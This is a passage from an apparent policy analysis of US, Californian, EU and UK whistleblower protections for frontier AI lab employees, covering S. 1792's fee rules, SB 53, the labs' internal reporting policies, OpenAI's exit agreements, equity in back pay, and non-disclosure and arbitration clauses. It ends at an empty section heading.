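Under S. 1792, an employee who wins receives compensatory damages, which "shall include" litigation costs, expert witness fees and reasonable lawyers' fees. Other whistleblower laws also treat fees as damages, including a 2007 federal transit safety statute that lists the same three items. Under AIR21, the Labor Department instead calculates the employee's expenses separately from damages.

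S. 1792 treats lawyers' fees as damages, which makes it less certain whether a judge or a jury would set them. Either side can demand a jury, and juries normally decide damages. Under federal procedure, judges set lawyers' fees after the trial unless the law requires the employee to prove them as part of the damages. A company could argue that S. 1792 requires this. But judges have set the fees themselves in Sarbanes-Oxley cases, where the wording is similar, and they would probably do the same under S. 1792.

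It could also be unclear what an employee can recover if someone else paid the lawyer. Damages compensate for a loss, and if a legal defence fund paid an engineer's lawyer, the engineer might seem to have lost nothing in legal fees. Under civil rights law, courts award market-rate fees to charities that represent clients for free. They would have good reason to do the same under S. 1792, because otherwise a company would save money whenever a charity represented someone it had dismissed.

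Under the federal rule on formal settlement offers, an employee who rejects an offer and then wins less may be unable to recover legal fees incurred after the offer if the statute defines fees as part of "costs". S. 1792 lists legal fees separately from litigation costs, so the employee could probably still recover them.

The $1,000 cap would probably not apply once a case moves to court. S. 1792 applies AIR21's rules and procedures only to complaints filed with the Secretary of Labor. Its rules for lawsuits don't mention the employer's fees.

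If the AIR21 clause that sets the $1,000 limit doesn't apply in court, the company has no right under S. 1792 to any fee, because the same clause is what lets an employer recover one. The American rule then applies. *Christiansburg* wouldn't help the company either, because the Supreme Court was interpreting a statute that offered fees to either side, while S. 1792 offers them only to a winning employee or contractor.

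The company could still ask a federal judge to punish bad faith or a court filing with no factual basis, and the Labor Department's $1,000 limit would not apply. An engineer who loses an honest case would not owe the company's legal fees at the Labor Department or in court, apart from ordinary court costs. One who invented evidence might owe $1,000 at the Labor Department and hundreds of thousands of dollars in court. Congress could make this clear by adding a sentence on employers' fees in court.

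### A worked example

Suppose the hypothetical engineer has been out of work for a year and brings a complaint. All the figures below are assumptions:

- The engineer has lost $300,000 in pay, which S. 1792 would double to $600,000.
- The engineer's lawyer works 500 hours at $400 an hour, worth $200,000, and is paid only if the engineer wins.
- The company's lawyers also work 500 hours, at $600 an hour, and charge $300,000.
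- The chance of winning is 40%. This is much higher than OSHA's rate of merit findings, because the engineer has good documents and takes the case to a full hearing or trial.
- Under the American rule, the lawyer takes a third of the award. Under the other two rules, the lawyer receives the $200,000 that the company pays and nothing from the award.
- There is no settlement, and the calculation ignores tax, interest, court costs, other damages and the value of getting the job back.

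The expected result is the average outcome if the engineer could bring the same case many times. Under loser pays, for example, the engineer has a 40% chance of gaining $600,000 and a 60% chance of losing $300,000, so the expected result is a gain of $60,000.

| Rule | Engineer wins | Engineer loses | Engineer's expected result | Lawyer's expected fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side pays its own | $400,000 | $0 | $160,000 | $80,000 |
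| One-way fee-shifting | $600,000 | $0 | $240,000 | $80,000 |
| Loser pays | $600,000 | −$300,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |

If the law provided only ordinary back pay, as AIR21 does, the engineer's expected result would be $80,000 if each side paid its own lawyers and $120,000 under one-way fee-shifting. Under loser pays, it would be a loss of $60,000, so an engineer with a 40% chance of winning would be better off not complaining and would need at least a 50% chance to break even.

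One-way fee-shifting does much less for the lawyer, whose expected fee is $80,000 for work worth $200,000. A lawyer who gets normal hourly fees for a win and nothing for a loss will lose money on average unless a win is certain. California's 1.75 multiplier would raise the expected fee to $140,000, but the lawyer would still need a 57% chance of winning to break even.

Lawyers therefore often ask for a share of the award as well. If the engineer's lawyer took a third of the combined $800,000, the expected fee would be about $107,000, and the lawyer would still need a 75% chance of winning to break even. A quick settlement pays the lawyer much better for the time spent. If the company settled for $150,000 after 40 hours' work, a third would be $50,000, more than three times the value of the lawyer's time. An engineer weighing an early offer should consider that the lawyer has this financial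 reason to recommend it.

If no lawyer would take the case on those terms, the engineer could pay by the hour. With double back pay and one-way fee-shifting, the engineer would still gain $120,000 on average, but would have a 60% chance of losing $200,000, which few people without a salary could afford.

### Counterclaims and threats of costs

A company can't counterclaim in a Labor Department case, but it can in federal court, which would raise the employee's costs. If the company's claim arises from the same events as the employee's, the company generally has to bring it in the same lawsuit or lose it. An engineer who copied files and then moves the case to court should therefore expect a counterclaim about the files.

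One-way fee-shifting protects the engineer only on the retaliation claim. A confidentiality agreement may require whoever loses a dispute over it to pay the winner's lawyers. S. 1792's ban on waiving rights should stop a company from using such a term to charge the engineer for the retaliation complaint, but the engineer could still owe fees for a genuine breach of confidentiality. Federal trade-secret law also lets a judge award fees against someone who took a secret wilfully and maliciously, or against a company that brought a trade-secret claim in bad faith.

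A lawsuit can be retaliation. S. 1792 would forbid employers to threaten or harass a person over the terms of their "post-employment", so a baseless claim against a dismissed engineer might break the law again. But the US Constitution protects the right to go to court. In *Bill Johnson's Restaurants v. NLRB* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the labour board could not stop an employer's well-founded lawsuit, even one filed to retaliate. A company with real evidence that the engineer took model weights could therefore sue.

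If a company sues someone for speaking to a government body, California law lets that person ask the judge to strike out the claim early. If the judge agrees, the company must pay the person's legal fees. This would help an engineer sued for telling the Attorney General about the open connection. The defence would be less reliable for the original message to a supervisor, which wasn't addressed to the government.

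Threatening to recover legal fees costs a company little. Suppose its lawyers write to an engineer two weeks after she files an OSHA complaint, estimating their fees at $300,000 and threatening to recover all of it from her. At the Labor Department, the most the company could recover is $1,000, and only if the complaint was frivolous or made in bad faith. An engineer with a lawyer would probably ignore the letter, but one without a lawyer might withdraw the complaint.

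Such letters are more credible in Britain, where tribunals have wider powers to award costs. Employers' lawyers often send a "costs warning" explaining why they think a claim is hopeless and offering to settle. If the worker refuses the offer and loses badly, the company can use the letter as evidence that continuing was unreasonable. A well-reasoned warning can save a worker from an expensive mistake, but workers without a lawyer may not be able to tell it from a bluff.

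Article 23 of the EU Whistleblower Directive requires member states to penalise anyone who brings vexatious proceedings against a whistleblower, retaliates against them, tries to obstruct a report or breaches the whistleblower's confidentiality. The penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", but each country sets the amounts. In France, a judge can fine someone up to €60,000 for an abusive lawsuit against a whistleblower. Article 23 also requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information.

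The Directive leaves the ordinary costs of a retaliation case to national law. France again goes further than the Directive requires by allowing a judge to order the employer to advance money for the whistleblower's legal costs during the case. The judge can also let the whistleblower keep the money whatever the outcome. None of the American laws in the table allows this, although an advance would help the engineer much more than a fee award that might arrive after 28 months.

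### Does the risk of paying costs deter the right people?

Employers have a reasonable complaint about one-way fee-shifting. In the worked example, the company spends $300,000 to defeat the engineer's case and can't recover it. An employee with a much weaker case could demand a $50,000 settlement, which would cost the company less than winning in court. Making losers pay the winner's legal fees would discourage such demands and compensate employers who had done nothing wrong.

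But a true complaint can still have a low chance of winning. The engineer's odds depend partly on documents that the company holds, and at the start neither the engineer nor the lawyer knows what they contain. A person who was punished for a warning may have only a 40% chance of proving it. A loser-pays rule would deter that person along with people whose complaints have no merit. It would also frighten individuals more than companies, since a $300,000 bill is a year's salary for the engineer.

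Evidence from Florida supports the employers. Between 1980 and 1985 the state made the loser in medical malpractice cases pay the winner's legal fees. The economists Edward Snyder and James Hughes found that patients dropped more claims under this rule, and those who went to trial won more often and received larger awards. This suggests that the rule removed weaker claims. Doctors' groups had supported it but later wanted it repealed, partly because patients who lost often couldn't pay.

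Britain's experience with tribunal fees suggests otherwise. From July 2013 the government charged workers £1,200 to take a whistleblowing or discrimination claim through a full hearing. The number of tribunal claims fell by about two-thirds before the UK Supreme Court struck down the fees in *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017). The proportion of successful claims also fell, though it should have risen if the fees had mainly discouraged weak claims.

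The two policies worked differently, which may explain the results. Florida's patients typically had lawyers who were paid only if they won and who could judge which claims were worth the risk. British workers had to pay the fee before the hearing, whether their claims were strong or weak, and many were claiming less than the fee. An AI engineer would be more like the British workers before finding a lawyer and more like the Florida patients afterward, though neither case directly shows how whistleblowers behave.

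Paying lawyers only if they win reduces the need to use costs to deter weak complaints. On the assumptions in the worked example, a lawyer would lose money on a case with a 40% chance of winning, so a much weaker case would have trouble attracting a lawyer. Employees can still file with OSHA without a lawyer, but OSHA turns most complaints away before the company has to answer them.

A high threshold such as New York's protects most honest employees from paying, but they can't be sure of that when they file. With a cap, they know the most they could owe. Congress could raise AIR21's limit to $5,000, and an engineer would still know that amount before deciding whether to complain. The new limit would still be only 1.7% of the company's bill in the example.

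## The labs' own complaint procedures

Reporting a danger internally costs nothing and needs no lawyer, so most employees will probably try it first. Since January 2026, SB 53 has set minimum standards for how large frontier developers handle such reports from covered employees (broadly, the staff who deal with catastrophic risk).

### What SB 53 requires

Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), a large frontier developer must:

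- provide a reasonable process for anonymously reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act
- update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and on what the company has done
- share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director whom the report accuses
- notify covered employees of their rights, which smaller frontier developers must do too.

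A company can give the notice by keeping it on display and sending an equivalent to new and remote staff, or by writing to every covered employee once a year and having them acknowledge it.

The Act sets no deadline for finishing an investigation and doesn't require an independent investigator, an appeal or a published procedure. A company that reports "still under review" every month may be complying. The exception for accused executives only removes the company's duty to show them the report and doesn't expressly forbid the company from showing it to them.

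Under SB 53, an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the anonymous channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. An engineer with a sincere but unreasonable fear could therefore use the channel and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them for reporting.

The second mismatch is in who receives the report. SB 53 protects a report to someone with authority over the employee, or to another *covered* employee who can investigate or correct the problem. A compliance officer who runs a hotline may fit neither description. A court would probably refuse to let a company punish someone for using a channel that the Act requires the company to provide. Still, an engineer who doesn't need anonymity would be safer sending the same report to a supervisor.

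LawAI thinks all employees can most likely use the channel to report violations of law, though only a select group can use it to report catastrophic risks. A network administrator who isn't sure they belong to that group should therefore say which law the company may have broken.

### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct includes breaches of law or company policy. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society.

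OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, usually from compliance, employee relations or security. The investigator gathers documents, interviews people and agrees the outcome with the appropriate manager. OpenAI promises an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. In some cases, it may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask about retaliation.

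OpenAI gives a safety concern a more limited review than a misconduct report. The compliance team and subject experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can refer the matter to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell the person who raised the concern when the review ends, but the 2-day and 30-day targets appear only in the misconduct procedure.

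Under these rules, the track for the invented engineer's report would depend on why the test environment was connected. An intentional breach of a testing policy counts as misconduct, while an accidental one looks more like a safety concern. The engineer may not know whether the breach was intentional, and would do well to report both possibilities. SB 53's monthly updates should apply on either track if the report meets the Act's conditions.

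OpenAI bans retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith, even about dangers that don't involve breaking the law. This protection is broader than what Californian law provides. But OpenAI's definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management". The invented company cited poor performance, so under the same policy it would have to decide whether its own explanation was honest.

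OpenAI's policy has no rule on bringing a lawyer, withdrawing a report or appealing. An anonymous reporter can refuse to answer further questions or meet the investigators, but OpenAI does not have to end its inquiry if the reporter wants to withdraw. It has a good reason to keep that choice, since stopping could leave a danger in place. But it could also drop an inquiry that the reporter wants to continue, with no outside official to object, whereas OSHA can question a withdrawal.

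Copying evidence for an internal report can expose an employee to an accusation of theft. OpenAI classes taking documents outside its IT system as theft "unless protected by law", and its security investigators may also handle that allegation. The statement published with the policy (OpenAI, 2026) also keeps the company's ban on revealing trade secrets, subject to the right to make protected disclosures.

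### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic has published a narrower document, which covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing the risks of more capable models. Internal policies cover other misconduct. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the first public version. Reports can be anonymous and go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. The recipient understands the subject but may also have approved the decision being reported.

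Anthropic describes internal reports of breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy as legally protected. AIWI asked which law the company meant. SB 53 would protect such a report if the breach also violates the framework that the Act requires and the reporter is a covered employee. In other cases, the employee might have only the company's promise to rely on.

*Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, found no public whistleblowing policy for Google DeepMind or Meta. Google has a public code of conduct that includes reporting channels and bans retaliation. Meta's code of conduct refers to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy" that the public couldn't retrieve, though Meta's hotline and harassment policy were available.

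The Future of Life Institute found no public whistleblowing policy at xAI, but the company's answers in the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) give some idea of its private one. xAI said the policy covered violations of law, but did not select the option for credible safety concerns when no specific rule has been broken. It offered anonymous reporting without specifying technical safeguards and set no timetable for replies. Devin Kim, who alleges that xAI fired him before a safety presentation, might therefore have had little to rely on in the policy unless the presentation concerned something illegal.

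In the table, "silent" means the published policy has no rule on the point. "Not assessed" means neither AIWI's review nor the institute's criteria covered it. "Not public" means an outsider can't check.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public document | Full policy, January 2026 | Policy on breaches of its scaling policy only, latest version March 2026 | Google's code of conduct | Code of conduct, harassment policy | None found |
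| Who receives or investigates a concern | Compliance; other teams investigate some misconduct | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president | Channels in the code | Channels in the code, including a hotline | Legal, HR or a manager |
| May the reporter bring a lawyer? | Silent | Not assessed | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Whom does the company's lawyer represent? | Silent; by law, the company | Not assessed; by law, the company | By law, the company | By law, the company | By law, the company |
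| Can the reporter withdraw, and does the inquiry stop? | Silent | Not assessed | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Appeal | Silent | No credit from the institute | Partial credit from the institute | No credit from the institute | No credit from the institute |
| Promise beyond the law | Yes, for good-faith safety concerns | Yes, for breaches of the scaling policy | Yes, by its 2025 answers | Yes, by the institute's assessment | Not by its 2025 answers |

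A lab's promise to do more than the law requires is worth less if employees can't enforce it. Most American technology workers are employed "at will", so the company can dismiss them for any lawful reason. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns that internal policies create enforceable rights only if the company says they do and hasn't disclaimed those rights in the employment contract.

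The survey asked companies whether their policies gave victims of retaliation concrete remedies, such as compensation or reinstatement. None of the four that answered (OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) selected that option. All except xAI had defined penalties for people who retaliate.

### When the company's lawyer asks the questions

In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege can cover what employees tell company lawyers during an internal investigation. The privilege belongs to the company because the company is the lawyers' client. The company can therefore give an employee's answers to a regulator, or refuse to give the employee the lawyers' notes in a later retaliation case.

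The engineer can still testify about the open connection, but AIWI points out that OpenAI has not ruled out claiming privilege over discussions of reports and investigations. Those discussions might include the best evidence of why a manager turned against the person who reported. If the company defends itself by citing the quality of its investigation, a judge may order it to disclose more.

Employees without a union generally have no right under US law to bring a lawyer to a company interview. They can consult one beforehand and ask at the start whom the interviewer represents. An engineer with only a few days would get most of the benefit of legal advice by having a lawyer read the written report before it is submitted.

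### Independent assessments

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June. The institute's staff scored nine companies from 0 to 10 on 29 aspects of their whistleblowing policies. They drew the criteria from an international standard, the EU Whistleblower Directive and International Chamber of Commerce guidelines, and added some specific to AI. A company got zero on any aspect for which the institute had no information.

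| Company | Average, late 2025 | Average, mid-2026 | Investigation process, mid-2026 | AI safety provisions, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | 3 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | 6 | 6 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2 | 8 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The earlier averages come from the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). The other four companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral, scored 0.5 or less in 2026.

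These averages are based on published rules and companies' answers to the institute's survey. Google comes second although it has no dedicated public policy, so its employees have to trust that its private rules match its answers. Meta's score more than doubled, but Meta answered the survey in 2026 and not in 2025, so some of the rise may reflect better disclosure rather than better protection.

Some individual scores are also doubtful. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy describes a hotline through which staff can talk to an anonymous reporter. It gave OpenAI full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but AIWI found no commitment to one in the policy. AIWI's reading fits the published text better, though OpenAI may have told the institute more in the survey.

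The low scores for investigations are more persuasive, because few companies had published commitments that would justify higher scores. Only OpenAI got credit for acknowledging reports within seven days, and only Google for offering any kind of appeal. No company got credit for measuring whether its system works or having an outsider certify it. Anthropic has promised to monitor its system and have it reviewed, but hadn't yet earned a point for that.

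AIWI studied one company, OpenAI, in more depth. It compared OpenAI's three-page 2024 policy with Transparency International's principles and the EU Directive. Academics, whistleblower groups and an employment lawyer reviewed the analysis. AIWI then gave its findings to OpenAI, which said it was already revising the policy. In a preliminary check of the 2026 version, AIWI found that OpenAI had wholly or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations.

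AIWI also noticed that the new policy doesn't mention the monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or notice of rights that SB 53 requires. OpenAI may still be complying, since a company can do all three without writing them into this document, but an employee who reads only the policy won't know to expect them.

Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, cite research showing that companies improve their internal policies when regulators take whistleblower protection seriously. OpenAI's revised policy fits that argument, since it appeared within two weeks of SB 53 taking effect and directs staff to the state Attorney General's hotline. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* is more sceptical and asks how much of OpenAI's original policy was public relations.

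Surveys of staff would be better evidence than either kind of document. The institute's standard for good practice is an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its evidence on the nine companies' reporting cultures includes no such survey. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' policies, but it campaigns for companies to publish those policies, so it is not neutral.

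Figures from other industries give some reason for caution about reporting internally. AIWI reports that about 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95% of the people in retaliation cases that the SEC documented. These figures describe different groups, so the relative rate of retaliation against internal reporters is unknown. If they described the same group, internal reporters would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as the rest. Part of that gap probably arises because employers can't easily punish people for reports they never hear about.

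### Whether an internal report counts

Under most of the relevant laws, a report made only inside the company can support a later retaliation complaint if it concerns a subject the law covers and reaches a person the law recognizes.

| Law | Does a report made only inside the company count? | Condition on who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| S. 1792 (not in force) | Yes | A supervisor, or someone with authority to address the problem |
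| AIR21 | Yes | The employer |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Yes | A supervisor, or someone with authority to investigate |
| Dodd-Frank | No | The employee must first report to the SEC |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can act |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Yes | A superior, or any employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
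| New York Labor Law 740 | Yes | A supervisor |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Yes | A supervisor |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes | The company's reporting channel |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Yes | The employer |

In New York, where employees must normally try the employer first, an engineer who writes straight to a regulator could weaken a good claim.

OpenAI's appendix for the EU could mislead employees about when the law protects them for going public. It suggests that the law may protect someone who does so after reporting "internally and/or to a competent authority" without result. Under Article 15 of the Directive, an unanswered internal report is not enough by itself.

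An internal report is also useful evidence, because a dated message shows when the company learned of the danger. SB 53's quarterly reports make it harder for directors to claim that nobody told them. An anonymous report proves less, since it doesn't show that the company knew who sent it.

### Waiting for the company's answer

The period for filing a retaliation complaint starts with the retaliation, not with the safety report. The hypothetical engineer therefore loses none of that period by waiting for a reply between the warning on 1 March and the dismissal on 12 April. But if the company had demoted the engineer on 20 March, the period for a complaint about the demotion would have started that day.

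After the dismissal, waiting becomes dangerous. Suppose the engineer tells the company's hotline on 20 April that the dismissal was retaliation, and the company follows OpenAI's timetable for misconduct:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 April | Dismissal |
| 20 April | Internal retaliation complaint |
| 12 May | Last day to file under section 11(c) |
| 20 May | Company's first update due |
| 20 June | Company closes its inquiry (assumed) |
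| 11 July | Last day to file under the AIR21 limit |
| 20 July to 4 August | Company may ask whether the engineer has suffered retaliation |

The company could follow its policy in full and still ask about retaliation after both federal deadlines had passed. OSHA doesn't pause the AIR21 period for an internal complaint. The US Supreme Court ruled the same way on federal discrimination claims in *Electrical Workers v. Robbins & Myers* (1976), where an employee had waited for a union grievance procedure. In Britain, an internal grievance doesn't stop the time limit for a tribunal claim either, though the compulsory conciliation before a claim does.

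California law is more lenient. In *McDonald v. Antelope Valley Community College District* (2008), the state's supreme court held that the deadline for a discrimination complaint could pause while an employee pursued an internal procedure in good faith. The pause applies only if the employer had timely notice and the delay does not unfairly harm it. That case concerned a public college with a formal procedure, and a judge might treat a company hotline differently.

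The engineer can avoid the problem by filing with the agency while the internal inquiry continues. Filing may make the company more defensive, but the engineer has already lost the job and has less goodwill to protect.

Under SB 53, a covered employee can also ask a court for a temporary order before the case is decided. The judge needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the rules, and must consider whether its conduct would deter other covered employees from speaking up. The order stays in force if the company appeals. An order could help an engineer without a salary more than several monthly updates would, but the engineer would need a lawyer to request it.

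## How frontier AI labs differ from aviation, nuclear power and finance

When an airline mechanic complains to OSHA about a dismissal, AIR21 requires the Labor Department to notify the safety regulator, the FAA, in writing of the complaint, its allegations and the substance of the evidence. When OSHA wrote its rules for these cases, it agreed with the airlines that safety questions belong to the FAA. If the mechanic later settles, the FAA still has the allegations and can inspect the aircraft.

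Congress went further for nuclear power. The Labor Department must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Energy of a worker's retaliation complaint, and neither agency may delay action on a substantial safety hazard because the complaint is pending. If the Labor Department finds no retaliation, the commission may not consider that finding when it decides whether the hazard exists.

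### Nobody to notify

S. 1792 would adopt the AIR21 procedure but leave out the notice to a regulator. In the text published by the US Congress, the notice goes to "each person named in the complaint, including the employer". If the hypothetical engineer complained and then settled, the company would know about the allegation, but no agency responsible for public safety would have to be told.

This matters most for withdrawals and settlements. OSHA can refuse to let an employee withdraw a complaint, but it has no authority over a lab's test environment. A promise of silence like the one in *Macktal* would also be worth more to an AI company, because there might be no regulator that already knew about the danger.

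The omission may not be deliberate. Sarbanes-Oxley has nearly the same wording, yet OSHA's rules for that statute provide for sending complaint materials to the SEC. The Labor Department could write a similar rule for AI, but it would have to find a recipient.

Ganz and Koch mention state attorneys general, California's Office of Emergency Services and federal regulators as possible recipients of AI disclosures. They argue that any such agency needs technical expertise and that some agency must have the power to act. The Office of Emergency Services is a reasonable candidate in California because it already receives developers' reports of critical safety incidents under SB 53. At the federal level, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the expertise and has tested frontier models by agreement with their developers. But it was not set up as a regulator and could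 not simply order a lab to close a network connection.

An engineer who wants only back pay and a fair reference might object to automatic notice because it would send the complaint, with its technical details, to another agency. Congress could limit the notice to the safety allegation and leave out the employment history.

In the EU, the AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models and runs a reporting channel specifically for AI. But a retaliation claim goes to a national court or authority, and the Whistleblower Directive doesn't require a court to pass on the safety allegation. An employee in Paris therefore has to report the danger separately. If they do, they can settle the job dispute without ending the AI Office's inquiry.

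### Arguing about danger

A mechanic who reports a missed inspection can usually name the rule that requires it. AIR21 protects employees who report actual or alleged violations of FAA orders, regulations and standards, so an OSHA investigator can look up the rule. An AI engineer whose complaint relies on a "substantial and specific danger" has to persuade the investigator that, for example, an open network connection could lead to serious harm.

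That argument makes a case slower and more expensive. The engineer might need an expert witness, and the company would probably hire its own. A lawyer deciding whether to take the case would have few earlier decisions to judge it by.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, think the bill makes this harder than necessary by requiring a "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger. They say that no comparable statute has this condition, and that an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. This somewhat overstates the burden, because the bill requires only a reasonable belief, not proof of either. Their stronger objection is that a company could open an internal ticket the day after the engineer's warning, do nothing else, and still claim to have responded.

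The difference between AI labs and older industries is shrinking as states turn the labs' safety promises into legal duties. An engineer in California can now cite a lab's breach of its published framework. But the federal bill, S. 1792, covers violations of federal law and not state law, so under that bill the engineer would have to present the same breach as a danger.

Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026) reports that British ministers have asked whether the existing categories of wrongdoing cover AI risks to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure. They have also asked whether the stricter test for telling a regulator deters people. Under that test, a worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, which is easier when reporting a leaking pipe than when forecasting what a model might do.

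### OpenAI's exit papers

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. The company asked departing employees to sign exit papers promising never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. According to documents obtained by the news site Vox, OpenAI gave two departing employees seven days to sign.

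Kokotajlo refused, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million. He said this was about 85% of his family's wealth.

Vox revealed the terms in May. On 18 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, and admitted that the provision should never have been in the exit papers. Within days, OpenAI released former employees from the promise not to criticise it, unless the promise was mutual. It also told them that it would not cancel their vested units, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

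On 4 June he and twelve others published the "right to warn" letter. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to punish employees who went public after other routes had failed. The signatories considered ordinary whistleblower laws insufficient because many of the risks "are not yet regulated" (quoted by LawAI).

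In July, anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the company had required employees to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities and to give up their right to government rewards. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. The complaint could go to the SEC because the agency bans agreements that impede reports of securities violations, but no equivalent rule covered reports about dangerous models.

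According to LawAI, the controversy helped persuade lawmakers that AI workers needed new protection, and S. 1792 was one result. Yet the bill might not have protected Kokotajlo, because it forbids punishing people for giving information to certain recipients, and he risked his equity by refusing to sign a contract. He would have had to show that OpenAI threatened his equity in response to an earlier warning, which would have been difficult because the company used similar documents for other departing employees.

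The bill would give more protection to someone who had already made a disclosure. Its ban on discrimination in the terms of "post-employment" should stop a company from cancelling a former employee's shares because they wrote to Congress.

### Whether double back pay includes shares

AI engineers can earn as much in shares as in salary. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. S. 1792 would double an employee's back pay but doesn't specify whether back pay includes shares.

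The employee can argue that back pay replaces what they would have earned without the dismissal, including shares. The company could answer that the value of shares in a private company is speculative, and cite *Shah v. Skillz* (2024), in which a California appeal court held that stock options were not "wages" under the state's Labor Code. That decision wouldn't bind a federal court interpreting "back pay" in a different statute, but it shows that the question is open.

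Suppose the invented engineer has a $300,000 salary and a $1.2 million share grant that vests evenly over four years. The company dismisses the engineer after two years, and a judge orders reinstatement one year later. During that year, $300,000 in shares would have vested. The figures in the table are based on a constant share price and exclude interest and legal fees.

| How the judge treats that year's shares | Payment under S. 1792 |
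|---|---|
| Not recoverable, so only the salary counts | $600,000 |
| Recoverable as damages, but not doubled | $900,000 |
| Part of back pay, and therefore doubled | $1.2 million |

None of these payments includes the $600,000 in shares that had already vested. If the company cancelled those shares, the engineer would have to ask for them back as a separate remedy, which the bill's wording, "any other appropriate remedy", should allow.

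Gitau and colleagues describe a remedy that covers only 20 to 30% of an employee's real loss, though they don't show the calculation. If the company in the example also cancelled the vested shares, the engineer would lose $1.2 million in total. Ordinary back pay on salary alone would cover a quarter of this, and double back pay half.

A changing share price would make the result harder to predict. If the price tripled during a 28-month case, the two sides would argue over whether to value the shares as of the day they should have vested or the day of the judgment. A judge could avoid part of this argument by ordering the company to hand over the shares.

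Shares in a private company don't help much with bills during the case. Sayidali and colleagues note that employees often depend on tender offers, in which the company arranges for staff to sell some of their shares. An engineer could own $600,000 in shares and still be unable to pay a lawyer. The company could offer access to the next sale as part of a settlement, and OSHA might find that access hard to value.

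### Silence clauses and arbitration

LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that frontier AI companies can neutralise whistleblower laws through the agreements they make employees sign. S. 1792's ban on waiving rights might come too late for an employee already silenced by such an agreement. Sayidali and colleagues report that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that broad non-disclosure agreements deter reports even when they are unenforceable. Employees often don't know that these agreements are unenforceable.

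This has happened at Google DeepMind in London, even though the law there already voids such terms. On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that her contract barred her from criticising the company for life. Andreas Kirsch, another former researcher, published the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He said that the clause had no exception for protected disclosures and that he had formally raised the problem in September without result.

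IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that a Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has also removed the lifelong restriction from its terms for new employees, but not from existing contracts. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that current staff want the clause deleted from those too. Even under British law, the clause could restrict criticism that isn't a protected disclosure, including much of what a researcher might want to tell a newspaper.

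An arbitration clause takes away an employee's right to a jury trial and most rights of appeal. It generally can't stop the employee from complaining to OSHA, but without the override of such clauses in S. 1792, it could block a later lawsuit. Sarbanes-Oxley has had a similar override for finance since 2010.

State claims can usually still be sent to arbitration, because federal arbitration law overrides most state attempts to restrict it. Suppose the engineer signed an arbitration clause and later moved a complaint under S. 1792 to federal court, with California claims attached. The company could leave the federal claim in court and ask the judge to send the California claims to an arbitrator. The engineer's lawyer would then have to argue two cases about one dismissal, and the decision in the first might be binding in the second. California employers normally pay the arbitrator, so the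 engineer wouldn't bear all of the extra expense.

### Outside testers, visas and the next job

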